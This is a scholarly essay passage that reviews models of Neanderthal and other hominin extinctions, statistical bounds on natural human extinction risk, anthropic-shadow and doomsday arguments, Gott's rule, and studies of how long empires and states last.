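Neanderthals might have died out even without competition from modern humans. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues, 2019) simulated populations of 50 to 5,000 Neanderthals over 10,000 years, with software that conservation biologists use for endangered animals. The simulations left out *H. sapiens* and assumed that Neanderthals matched modern humans in every relevant ability. Birth and death rates came from living hunter-gatherers.

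Inbreeding had surprisingly little effect. With the number of harmful hidden mutations that geneticists estimate for people today, it threatened only populations that started with 50 members. Even if the Neanderthals had consisted of a hundred isolated bands of 50, the species would have died out only if every band had, and each band had perhaps a one in ten chance of dying out.

Allee effects were much more dangerous. These are the difficulties a population faces because it is small or thinly spread, such as finding a mate or enough helpers to hunt and look after children. Vaesen and colleagues modelled the share of women who give birth in a year as

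E = p₀*N*/(*N* + *A*)

where p₀ is the share in a large population, *N* is the number of people and *A* is the strength of the effect. They set p₀ at one third, which means one birth every three years. In a population of 1,000, all ten simulations ended in extinction once *A* reached 301. That reduces E to about a quarter, or one birth every four years. At least one simulation ended in extinction with births 3.6 years apart.

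Vaesen and colleagues argue that fatal Allee effects needn't have been extreme, because birth intervals among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because their simulated population grows by only about 0.8 percent a year even with births three years apart, and an interval of four years is enough to make it shrink. Living groups that have such intervals without shrinking must have lower death rates than the simulated population or some other advantage. Nobody has measured *A* for any human population.

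Another model was similarly sensitive to death rates. In *Living on the edge*, a fall of less than 1.5 percent in the survival of the youngest children wiped out the Neanderthals in under 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4 percent did so in 10,000. When a new disease cut infant survival by 10 percent, they disappeared much faster than the archaeological record suggests. Small disadvantages can therefore explain the extinction, but many different ones could have caused it, and the models don't show which did.

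The main difficulty with explaining the Neanderthals' extinction by chance is its timing. Genetic estimates put their effective population, roughly the number who bred, at 3,000 to 3,900 for most of their history. If their extinction had been equally likely at any time in 390,000 years, the chance of it falling in the 7,000 years after modern humans reached north-western Europe was only about 2 percent. To explain the timing, Vaesen and colleagues suggest that groups of *H. sapiens* may have settled between Neanderthal groups and cut them off from each other, which would have made every danger of a small population worse even without competition for food. They present chance as a null hypothesis, an explanation to rule out before adding others.

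### Absorption into our own species

Some anthropologists think that Neanderthals disappeared by merging with modern humans. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (Amadei, Lin and Fattorini, 2025) models small Neanderthal groups that repeatedly took in a few modern humans. The model gives neither species an advantage. It treats the supply of modern humans as unlimited, which is a fair approximation only if they greatly outnumbered Neanderthals.

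Between arrivals, interbreeding mixes the two species' genes but leaves their proportions unchanged. Each arrival lowers the Neanderthal share a little, and nothing raises it again. If newcomers make up a fraction *m* of the group in each generation, the Neanderthal share after *n* generations is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. At 1 percent per generation, with generations of 25 years, the share falls to 1 percent after about 11,500 years. At 0.4 percent per generation, this takes almost 29,000 years. Amadei and colleagues used a more detailed version of this model and found that nearly complete replacement would take 10,000 to 30,000 years.

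That is longer than the final overlap in Europe. They reply that contact began much earlier, since Neanderthal genomes contain DNA from interbreeding with modern humans 200,000 to 250,000 years ago. But steady dilution evidently did not follow, because Neanderthals were still genetically distinct 150,000 years later.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) found no recent modern human DNA in 27 Neanderthals from ten sites in Belgium and France. If Neanderthals had taken in modern humans generation after generation, the last of them should carry a lot of it. One of the 27, from Goyet in Belgium, lived about 45,000 years ago and yielded a high-quality genome. If modern humans had contributed 1 percent of the Neanderthal gene pool in each generation after they arrived 47,000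 years ago, more than half of that genome would have come from *H. sapiens*.

This is strong evidence against Amadei and colleagues' model, at least in that region, but it doesn't rule out Neanderthals joining modern human groups. Living people outside Africa have inherited about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so some children with Neanderthal parents or grandparents must have grown up in modern human groups. If enough Neanderthals joined these groups, Neanderthal communities could have shrunk without receiving any modern human genes.

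The same genomes also weaken the case that inbreeding contributed to the extinction. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* argues from malformed bones that it did, and earlier genomes from the Altai Mountains in Siberia came from people whose parents were close relatives. But the Belgian and French Neanderthals show no sign of mating between close relatives, and their harmful mutations didn't build up over time, so a gradual genetic decline is unlikely to have caused their extinction. The Altai was at the eastern edge of the Neanderthals' range, and its small, isolated groups may have been unusual. Allee effects could still have operated in the west, because they depend on how many people live nearby and leave no such trace in the genome.

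Another test is whether Neanderthals disappeared from each region before or after *H. sapiens* arrived. Competition requires an overlap, while chance and climate don't. Modern humans were living elsewhere in north-western Europe by 47,000 years ago, but radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that the two species never overlapped in Belgium. If so, the absence of modern human DNA there may simply mean that they never met, and local competition can't have caused the disappearance. However, contamination may have made some of the youngest Neanderthal dates too recent, and an error of a few thousand years is enough to create or remove an overlap.

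Knowing how many people there were would also help, because a large advantage in finding food should have produced denser populations of *H. sapiens* in the same landscapes. But Amadei and colleagues cite estimates for Eurasia that range from a few thousand breeding individuals to a total population in the millions, which is too wide a range to test this prediction.

The causes may also have differed between regions. *Exploring Late Pleistocene hominin dispersals, coexistence and extinction with agent-based multi-factor models* (2022) simulated several migrations out of Africa. In most of them, the newcomers only partly replaced the existing population, and the two coexisted for a long time. Comparing the simulations with the archaeological evidence suggested that different combinations of climate, food-gathering efficiency and birth rates were responsible in different regions. That seems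 the most plausible explanation, although a model with so many adjustable parts is also harder to refute.

### Climate and the earlier extinctions

Competition with *H. sapiens* can't explain every extinction. *H. erectus* was last alive on Java between 117,000 and 107,000 years ago, and *H. sapiens* reached the area only about 60,000 years ago.

Raia and colleagues argue that climate was the main cause of the extinctions. They matched 2,754 dates from archaeological sites to a reconstruction of past temperature, rainfall and plant growth, and divided each species' history into periods. They then compared the range of climates each species occupied in each period with the full range it had ever occupied. Each of the six species kept roughly the same range for most of its history. The range shrank sharply in the last period of *H. erectus*, *H. heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals, but not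 in that of *H. sapiens* or the two species that probably evolved into others.

A species that is dying out for any reason occupies fewer places, and therefore fewer climates, so Raia and colleagues checked whether the land area each species occupied had shrunk too. They found no matching drop in area for Neanderthals or *H. heidelbergensis*. The area occupied by *H. erectus* did shrink, although the decline began earlier. The fall in the range of climates also disappeared when they shuffled the climates among the sites, which suggests that it isn't just a result of how many sites there were in each period.

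Raia and colleagues then used each species' earlier climate preferences to estimate how exposed it was to the changes that followed. All three extinct species were more exposed than *H. sapiens*. Neanderthals were more exposed even when the estimate used only their preferences from before modern humans reached Europe. However, the range of climates they last lived in was narrow but not unusual for them, and Raia and colleagues accept that competition probably added to the danger. The evidence for *H. erectus* and *H. heidelbergensis* is coarser, because their last periods are around a hundred times as long as the 1,000-year steps used for Neanderthals. Many things unrelated to climate can happen to a species in 100,000 years.

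Van Holstein and Foley looked for signs of competition among human species. If species compete for the same resources, then the more species there are, the less often new ones should appear and the more often existing ones should die out. In the genus *Homo* they found the opposite. New species tended to appear when there were already many, and extinctions were more frequent when there were few. They know of no other group with this pattern of extinction.

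Competition could still produce this pattern if one successful species replaced several others, because the extinctions would come close together and continue as the number of species fell. Van Holstein and Foley suggest that *H. erectus* may have replaced the earliest *Homo* species in this way, and *H. sapiens* the later ones. They can't rule out that climate caused the extinctions instead, because their models didn't compare the two explanations.

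The result also depends heavily on the corrected dates. With these, more than 99 percent of the statistical estimates showed extinction rising as the number of species fell, compared with only 77 percent using the published dates. Because the corrected dates place the extinctions of Neanderthals and *H. erectus* tens of thousands of years too late, the 99 percent figure probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

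Recent work on *H. floresiensis* also points to climate. Researchers first thought the species survived until less than 20,000 years ago, long after *H. sapiens* reached the region. In 2016 Thomas Sutikna and colleagues redated Liang Bua, the cave where it was found, and concluded that its bones were between 100,000 and 60,000 years old and its most recent tools about 50,000 years old. Modern humans were using the cave by about 46,000 years ago, so it is now unclear whether the two species ever met.

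In 2025 Michael Gagan and colleagues used a stalagmite from a cave near Liang Bua to reconstruct past rainfall. They found that annual rainfall fell by more than a third between about 76,000 and 61,000 years ago, and that summers became especially dry. Remains of *Stegodon*, which *H. floresiensis* ate, became scarce at around the same time. Gagan's team suggests that the animals left in search of water and *H. floresiensis* followed, perhaps towards the coast, where it could have met *H. sapiens*. The drought is a good explanation for why *H. floresiensis* abandoned Liang Bua, but a weaker one for its extinction, because nearly everything known about the species' last 50,000 years comes from that one cave.

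### Lost branches of our own species

Groups of *H. sapiens* that lived in the Levant more than 100,000 years ago also died out. Some of their relatives left DNA in Neanderthals but no known descendants among people today.

Some of the first modern humans in Europe also died out. In 2024 Arev Sümer and colleagues published genomes from people who lived about 45,000 years ago at Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. These people belonged to a single population of perhaps a few hundred, which has no living descendants. A man who lived about 40,000 years ago at Peștera cu Oase, in what is now Romania, had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back. His group also contributed little or no ancestry to later Europeans.

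These people had whatever advantages in ability *H. sapiens* had over Neanderthals, yet their lines ended at about the same time. That supports Vaesen and colleagues' emphasis on small, scattered groups. *H. sapiens* also had populations in Africa and Asia, so later migrants could resettle land where the first arrivals had failed. Neanderthals may have had no populations elsewhere to replace those that died out, so the kind of local failures that *H. sapiens* survived could have ended their species.

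Our ancestors may also have come close to extinction long before *H. sapiens* existed. In 2023 Wangjie Hu and colleagues analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that the ancestral population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed there for about 117,000 years. Their method counts how many genetic variants occur in one person, in two, in three and so on. When a population crashes, it loses variants and the survivors are more closely related, which changes these counts in their descendants.

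Other geneticists doubt that the crash happened. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song argue that it is probably a statistical artefact, and Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found that population histories without it fit the data about as well. Another reason for doubt is that the signal was clear only in African populations, even though everyone alive today would have descended from the same survivors. Hu and colleagues think that a later bottleneck, when people left Africa, hid the signal in everyone else.

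Divided populations can also complicate such estimates. In 2025 Cousins, Aylwyn Scally and Richard Durbin proposed that our ancestors split into two populations about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago, with one contributing about 80 percent of our ancestry. Their model also includes a severe bottleneck, but only in one of the two populations, soon after the split. The crash that Hu and colleagues describe is therefore unproven, and estimates of how fragile our lineage is should not count it as a known near-extinction.

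If our ancestors did survive for over 100,000 years with fewer than half as many breeding individuals as the Neanderthals had, small numbers alone would be a less convincing explanation for the Neanderthals' extinction. But our ancestors may have been lucky, and we could only be here to study them if they survived.

### Whether the last extinctions had a common cause

Neanderthals, Denisovans and *H. floresiensis* were all probably alive 70,000 years ago, and none has left reliably dated remains from the last 30,000 years. *H. luzonensis*, from the Philippines, may have disappeared in the same period. At a constant rate of one extinction per million species-years, each species would have about a 4 percent chance of dying out within 40,000 years, and the chance of all three doing so independently would be about 1 in 17,000. At 1.5 extinctions per million species-years, it would still be only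 about 1 in 5,000.

These odds somewhat exaggerate the case, because the period was chosen after seeing when the species disappeared. Even so, it is unlikely that all three disappeared for unrelated reasons. The obvious shared cause is the spread of *H. sapiens*. Living people carry both Neanderthal and Denisovan DNA, which is good evidence of contact in two of the three cases. It is much harder to show that contact led to extinction. The climate was also changing across the whole region, which could have weakened several species at once.

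A more capable relative may therefore have driven a human species to extinction more than once, although researchers haven't proved this even for Neanderthals, the case people most often compare with advanced AI. It is clearer that intelligence didn't prevent extinction. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, made complex tools and had already survived several ice ages.

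## What humanity's survival so far can tell us

*Homo sapiens* has not died out, so we can't compare its total lifespan with those of other human species. But it has survived for at least 200,000 years, which would be unlikely if its chance of extinction had been high. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this to set an upper limit on the natural hazard, meaning the combined yearly chance that asteroids, eruptions, disease or any other danger not caused by humans wipes out the species. Their method doesn't rely on a list of dangers, so it also covers those that nobody has thought of.

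### Bounds from 200,000 years

If the hazard *h* has been constant, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−ht). A high enough *h* would make 200,000 years of survival very surprising. Setting the chance to one in a million and solving for *h* gives

*h* = ln(1,000,000)/*t* = 13.8/200,000 ≈ 0.000069

or about 1 in 14,000 per year. Setting the chance to 10 percent gives ln 10/*t*, or about 1 in 87,000 per year. Any higher rate would make the record less likely still. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural hazard is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. If the hazard has varied, the same limits apply to its average.

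This reasoning has a gap, because 10 percent is the chance of the record if the rate is 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the rate is that high. To work out the second chance, we need to know how plausible each rate was before considering the record. If all rates were equally plausible, the two chances are the same, and there is a 90 percent chance that the rate is below 1 in 87,000. Someone with strong independent evidence of a high rate could reasonably give a lower chance.

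These figures are upper bounds, because humanity's survival so far is consistent with any lower rate, including zero. They are also loose. An annual extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 implies a mean lifetime of more than 87,000 years, while the shortest fossil estimate for mammals is about 560,000 years. The survival record rules out exceptional human fragility, but fossils are better evidence of how long a species like ours might last.

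The frequency of known catastrophes is consistent with the bounds. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. One estimate puts very large volcanic eruptions at one every 17,000 years. That is more often than once every 87,000 years, but most of these eruptions can't have threatened the species. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago was the most severe in 2 million years, and people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

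### Whether the record of the genus applies to us

The bounds tighten if the record starts earlier:

| Starting point | Length of record | Hazard that gives the record a 10% chance | Hazard that gives it a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Moroccan fossils | 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
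| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 years | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 145,000 |

The last row is the least relevant to our own species because it covers the survival of the whole genus, and at least five species in the genus died out during those 2 million years. The genus bound of 1 in 870,000 per year is equivalent to about 1.15 extinctions per million years. The rate for human species may be as high as 1.5, so the bound could be too low for a single species.

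It is safer to use the 200,000 or 315,000 years of *Homo sapiens* and to count the extinctions of its relatives separately. Treating the 2 million years as the record of our own surviving line, without counting the others, would be survivorship bias. At 1.5 extinctions per million years, a given line has only a 5 percent chance of lasting 2 million years. If there were six independent lines, the chance that at least one lasted would be about 26 percent, so the existence of one survivor is not strong evidence of a low hazard.

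### Dangers that have changed

The bounds apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become less severe. They don't cover nuclear weapons, for example, which have existed only since 1945. The same method applied to those 81 years gives a bound of 1 in 35 per year at the 10 percent level, which rules out almost nothing.

In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) argues that the distinction between natural and human dangers is unreliable. Asteroids and eruptions may be about as frequent as they were 200,000 years ago, but their effects depend on how people live. A solar storm like the one that disrupted telegraphs in 1859 would have done almost no harm for most of human history, but today it could cut off electricity and damage satellites. Small asteroids exploding in the atmosphere can resemble nuclear attacks, and Baum counts seven cases between 1990 and 2018 in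 which such an explosion prompted some military reaction. A disease that once killed an isolated band and left no trace could now spread around the world.

Baum accepts that the risk of natural extinction looks low if the hazard has been constant. He estimates the yearly risk with a standard formula for things that have not yet failed, 1/(3*n*), where *n* is the number of years so far. For 200,000 years, this gives about 2 in a million per year, which is a best guess rather than an upper bound. At that rate, humanity would have had about a 72 percent chance of surviving this long.

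His main objection is that the record doesn't cover the collapse of civilisation, which he thinks could be nearly as bad as extinction in the long run. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, so the same method puts an upper bound of 1 in 4,300 on the yearly risk of collapse, at the 10 percent level. For a global industrial civilisation about 200 years old, the bound is 1 in 87. Civilisation also hasn't yet survived a complete cycle of ice age and warm period, although greenhouse gases have probably postponed the next ice age by at least 30,000 years.

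Most of Baum's examples threaten civilisation more than the species, so they don't show the extinction bounds are wrong. Disease is the strongest challenge to the bounds, but to cause extinction, a pathogen would have to reach and kill almost everyone, including people in remote places. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest using the bounds to test such claims. Someone who thinks natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must also think modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious bound allows.

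Technology has also reduced some natural dangers, or at least the uncertainty about them. Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 500,000 years on average. Astronomers have found about 95 percent of these asteroids, and in 2020 Ord put the chance of an impact in the next century at 1 in 120,000. That is about 1 in 12 million per year, far below any bound inferred from how long humanity has survived.

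### The anthropic shadow

A different objection is that anyone who checks will find that their ancestors survived, however high the risk of extinction was. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where there are observers.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that past records understate the danger of the worst catastrophes, because no observers remain where those catastrophes ended intelligent life. If 200 planets like Earth each had an even chance of a huge eruption in a given million years, we would expect eruptions on 100 of them. If intelligent life survived on only 10 of those, 110 planets would have observers, and 10 of these, or 9 percent, would have had an eruption. Observers who took 9 percent for the chance of an eruption would underestimate the true figure, 50 percent, by a factor of 5.5.

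In general, if *P* is the chance of a catastrophe and *Q* is the chance of surviving one, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is

*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*)

As *Q* approaches zero, this share also approaches zero, however large *P* is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can't give a reliable estimate of the probability of any event that nobody could survive. They call the region of unobservable catastrophes the anthropic shadow. It is largest for severe and recent events, and they think it may explain why there are few very large, recent impact craters.

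They expect the bias to matter most where the evidence comes mainly from Earth, as it does for supervolcanoes and, to a large extent, asteroids. Astronomers can estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies, where the explosions did not threaten life on Earth, so the bias affects those estimates less.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this bias could affect their bounds. They assumed that early humans had to take a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. In their simplest model, this step has the same chance of happening every year. Even if that chance is extremely small, the bound of 1 in 87,000 loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

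The change is small because observers in a dangerous world would usually have a short past. If extinction came after 1,000 years on average and the step normally took a million, very few species would ever produce observers, but those that did would typically do so within about 1,000 years. So our much longer record would still be surprising.

The bias becomes serious if observers can't appear early. In the extreme case, science always takes 190,000 years to develop, so every observer has at least that much history and only the last 10,000 years provide any information. The bound then loosens to 1 in 4,300. A model in which humans must pass many steps in sequence can loosen it nearly as much.

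Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed delay implausible, because development usually depends partly on chance. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This shows that the timing of some cultural changes varied, but it is weaker evidence about the timing of science. If civilisation requires a warm, stable climate, it had only two opportunities in the last 200,000 years, between about 130,000 and 115,000 years ago and in the last 10,000 years or so. Still, even a modest chance of developing science in the earlier period would limit the bias, because if the world were very dangerous, most observers would live in that period.

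### Whether the shadow matters

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is necessary. Our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, even though we couldn't have had different evidence. If nobody could survive an eruption and life has lasted a very long time, such eruptions are probably rare.

He argues that the factor of 5.5 correctly describes only what survivors should expect to find if they already know that the true rate is 50 percent. But they don't know the true rate, and their long survival is itself evidence that it is low.

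Suppose that a planet has had one eruption in 11 periods, that only one eruption in ten is survivable, and that the true chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Among survivors, having exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues emphasise. The combined evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 70 to 1. That is also the frequency the survivors observe, so they can take their record at face value.

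Thomas supports this with a thought experiment about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Both study the Earth's eruptions. Jill would exist even if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, so she has no reason to correct for selection. Jack knows everything she does about the eruptions. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be more likely under one eruption rate than another. Jack and Jill should therefore reach the same estimate of the rate.

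Survivorship bias can still be a problem. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their age is no evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher chose them for their age. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Like the centenarians, Mussini's eight intelligent lineages were selected for having survived.

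Thomas also identifies a specific mistake in the test by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They took it as given that humans would become observers at some point, and asked what the length of the record added. But a species is more likely to last long enough to produce observers if the hazard is low, so the existence of observers is also evidence. The chance that humans survive for *t* years and become observers within that time is

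*F*(*t*) × e^(−ht)

where *F*(*t*) is the chance that a species that survives that long has produced observers. This chance doesn't depend on *h*, so it has no effect on how strongly the evidence favours one hazard over another. The original bounds therefore stand, even with a fixed delay.

The same disagreement affects estimates of vacuum decay, a hypothetical event that would destroy every planet it reached. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the fact that the Earth formed fairly late in the history of the universe, so that they didn't have to rely on our survival. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that such events occur less than once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas uses survival directly and gets a stronger limit of once every 4.5 billion years.

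Thomas's argument seems right, but it depends on a disputed principle. An eruption that wiped out humanity would change how many people ever live, and some philosophers think this should affect what a person infers from being one of them. Thomas thinks ordinary reasoning about chance shouldn't depend on such effects. The dispute makes little practical difference to the bounds on human extinction risk unless observers were very unlikely to appear much earlier than they did.

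### Gott's rule

Survival so far can also be used to predict how much longer something will last. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott assumed that there is nothing special about the moment at which we observe something. If so, we are equally likely to be at any point in its total lifetime, and there is a 95 percent chance that we are neither in the first 2.5 percent nor in the last. At the 2.5 percent point, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at the 97.5 percent point it is 1/39 as long. The chance that something will last at least another *Y* times its present age is

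1/(1 + *Y*)

For a species aged 200,000 years, the 95 percent range is another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. For a civilisation that has used radio for 100 years, it is another 2.6 to 3,900 years. The answer depends almost entirely on what we choose to measure:

| What has to last | Present age | 95% range for its future | Chance of another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million years | 51,000 to 78 million years | 99.95% |
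| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 years | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 99.5% |
| Civilisation of any kind | 10,000 years | 260 to 390,000 years | 91% |
| Civilisation with radio | 100 years | 2.6 to 3,900 years | 9% |

These results don't contradict each other, since people could stop using radio and still survive. But estimating how long "humanity" will last requires choosing the relevant row, and the rule doesn't help with that. In Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007), the philosopher Bradley Monton infers from technology's short history that, without other evidence, it probably won't last long. He adds that people can improve its chances, for example by settling other planets.

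Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the assumption about the present moment doesn't justify these predictions. If we know only that something is in progress, it has a 50 percent chance of being less than halfway through. But once we learn its age, we should start from what we know about how long such things usually last and rule out only the lifetimes shorter than that age. A 200,000-year-old species with a constant risk of extinction and a mean lifetime of one million years has an 82 percent chance of lasting another 200,000 years, but Gott's rule gives 50 percent.

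Gott's rule is correct for someone who knows almost nothing. If the hazard is constant and every possible rate was equally plausible at the start, averaging over the rates that remain plausible after *t* years of survival gives exactly 1/(1 + *Y*). The same starting assumption turned the 10 percent figure of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues into a probability. Their method therefore gives Gott's rule if we ignore all other evidence about how long species last.

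Gott's rule can do badly when there is other evidence. Caves describes Gott's 1996 prediction for the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917. The rule gave them a 10 percent chance of winning by 2005. If each of the 30 teams had an equal chance every year, the figure would be 26 percent. The White Sox won in 2005. One win proves little, but the second estimate takes into account the number of teams, which is obviously relevant and which Gott's rule ignores.

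In a more systematic test, reported in *Space Longevity*, Gott applied the rule to the 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his original paper appeared. About 94.6 percent of the predictions were right, with one case still undecided. This is good evidence that the rule works on average for a mixed group observed at an arbitrary time, but it doesn't show that the rule is the best guide to how long any one leader will stay in power, since someone who knew the date of the next election could often make a better prediction.

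Gott defended applying his rule to humans on the grounds that there are no data on the lifetimes of other intelligent species, but other human species provide some. At their rate of 1.5 extinctions per million species-years, the 95 percent range for our future would be about 17,000 to 2.5 million years, although this ignores uncertainty about the rate and any effect of technology. Gott's rule is more defensible for a civilisation with radio, because we have no examples of one ending, but the range it predicts is too wide to be of much use.

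### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed, counts people instead of years. Suppose that either 200 billion or 20 trillion humans will ever live, and that both totals seem equally likely. A woman learns that she is roughly the 100 billionth. If she was equally likely to be any human who ever lives, her chance of having that position is 1 in 200 billion with the smaller total and 1 in 20 trillion with the larger. The smaller total is now 100 times as likely as the larger, so she should be about 99 percent sure that humanity will end relatively soon.

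The best-known reply, called the self-indication assumption, is that her existence is also evidence. If she might never have been born, a future with 100 times as many people was 100 times as likely to include her. This exactly cancels the effect of learning her position, so the two totals are equally likely again. The assumption's drawback is that it favours any theory that implies more people, before anyone has looked for evidence that they exist.

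In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) rejects the argument on different grounds, using the principle behind his later case against the anthropic shadow. If a fair coin will decide between the two totals, the woman should still think each has a 50 percent chance after learning her position, because she knows the coin is fair.

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) presents a related argument that may be harder to answer. It starts from the claim that we are very unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live. But if humanity has a long future, we seem to be among them, because what happens now could shape all of it. That would be a reason to doubt that the future will be long. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the original's main flaw, but that we can still resist its conclusion.

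## How long states and bodies of knowledge have lasted

Humanity's full lifespan is not yet known, but hundreds of states have begun and ended. Most of the people who lived under them survived the change. The political scientist Rein Taagepera observes that empires tend to stay near their greatest size for a few centuries, or even a few years, before they shrink or collapse, and that new states with other names and identities replace them.

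A state can end without its people losing what they know. In China, a new dynasty usually kept its predecessor's script, classics and much of its bureaucracy. Mycenaean Greece lost more when its palaces fell around 1200 BCE. Central government, monumental building and writing disappeared and the population shrank, according to *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Bangladesh Post), a reprint of a BBC article by the collapse researcher Luke Kemp and his co-authors. But people still lived in Greece and spoke Greek, and several centuries later they began writing again by adapting the Phoenician alphabet.

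Statistics on how long states last mix these outcomes. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) explains that an end date may mark a complete breakdown, a coup that replaced one ruling family with another, or a change of political form, such as Rome's from republic to empire. The figures therefore measure how long regimes lasted, and most of the endings were much milder than "collapse" suggests.

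### Constant or rising risk

Arbesman (2011), in *The Life-Spans of Empires*, studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. Their lifetimes fit a model with a mean of about 220 years, in which an empire has roughly a 0.45 percent chance of ending each year, whatever its age.

Ciliberti (2025) repeated the analysis in *On the Life Cycle of Empires* with 168 empires from the last 5,000 years. Their lifespans followed the same shape of distribution, with a longer mean of 298 years. If an empire's risk of ending stayed constant as it aged, that mean would imply a median of about 207 years, and the actual median was 210. Ciliberti found no significant departure from the expected curve in a standard test, but notes that this doesn't prove the curve is right.

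Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, also finds a constant hazard of 0.35 percent a year in an earlier list of 87 civilisations that Kemp compiled. This adds little evidence because Harper fitted a line to a small number of cumulative counts, and his half-life of 82 years contradicts his rate, which implies about 198 years.

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They studied 324 premodern states in the MOROS database using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off, whereas a person's risk of dying keeps climbing in old age. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that the team found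 the same pattern in Seshat, a separate database with 291 polities.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose that one group of states has a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year. In another group the hazard starts at zero, rises steadily to 1 percent at age 200 and stays there. About 37 percent of each group reaches 200 years, but the two histories look quite different:

| Age | Still in existence, constant hazard | Still in existence, rising hazard | Chance of another century, constant hazard | Chance of another century, rising hazard |
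|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% | 61% | 78% |
| 100 years | 61% | 78% | 61% | 47% |
| 200 years | 37% | 37% | 61% | 37% |
| 300 years | 22% | 14% | 61% | 37% |

Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow?* reports that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, even though the emperors grew old. So states with a constant hazard could still be deteriorating internally. The constant hazard would only show that deterioration didn't determine when they ended.

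### What the dates do to the result

With only 41 empires, Arbesman could have missed a moderate rise in risk, but a small sample is a less convincing explanation for Ciliberti's result. The two larger studies probably disagree mostly because they counted different things.

It can be hard to decide when a state has ended. Crusaders seized Constantinople and partitioned the Byzantine Empire in 1204, and the Ottomans took the city in 1453. The Byzantine state therefore lasted either 809 or 1,058 years from the division of the Roman Empire in 395. Ciliberti counts Rome and Byzantium as one very long-lived empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. If three dynasties rule the same kingdom for 300 years each, we can record one lifespan of 900 years or three of 300. The second choice removes a long lifespan and adds three endings at the same age, which makes states appear more likely to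 end as they get older.

China has had too few dynasties for their dates to settle much about how the risk of ending changes with age. Kemp cites a study of 22 dynasties whose lifetimes fitted a power law, under which that risk falls with age. Yet Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023) that Chinese dynasties lasted no more than around 300 years. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2024) reports that the ageing trend Scheffer's team found remained when they left dynasties out.

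A more serious problem is that short-lived states are less likely to get into the list. Kemp required a state to have institutions that could function without depending on the ruler's charisma. That is a sensible definition, but it tends to exclude kingdoms that fell apart when their founder died, which are the ones that would show a high risk of ending early. Very brief states are also the least likely to have left records. If 1,000 states face a constant hazard of 0.5 percent a year, about 221 of them end within 50 years. If historians never hear of half of those, the risk in the first 50 years appears to be 12 percent instead of 22, and it seems to rise later even though the real risk is constant.

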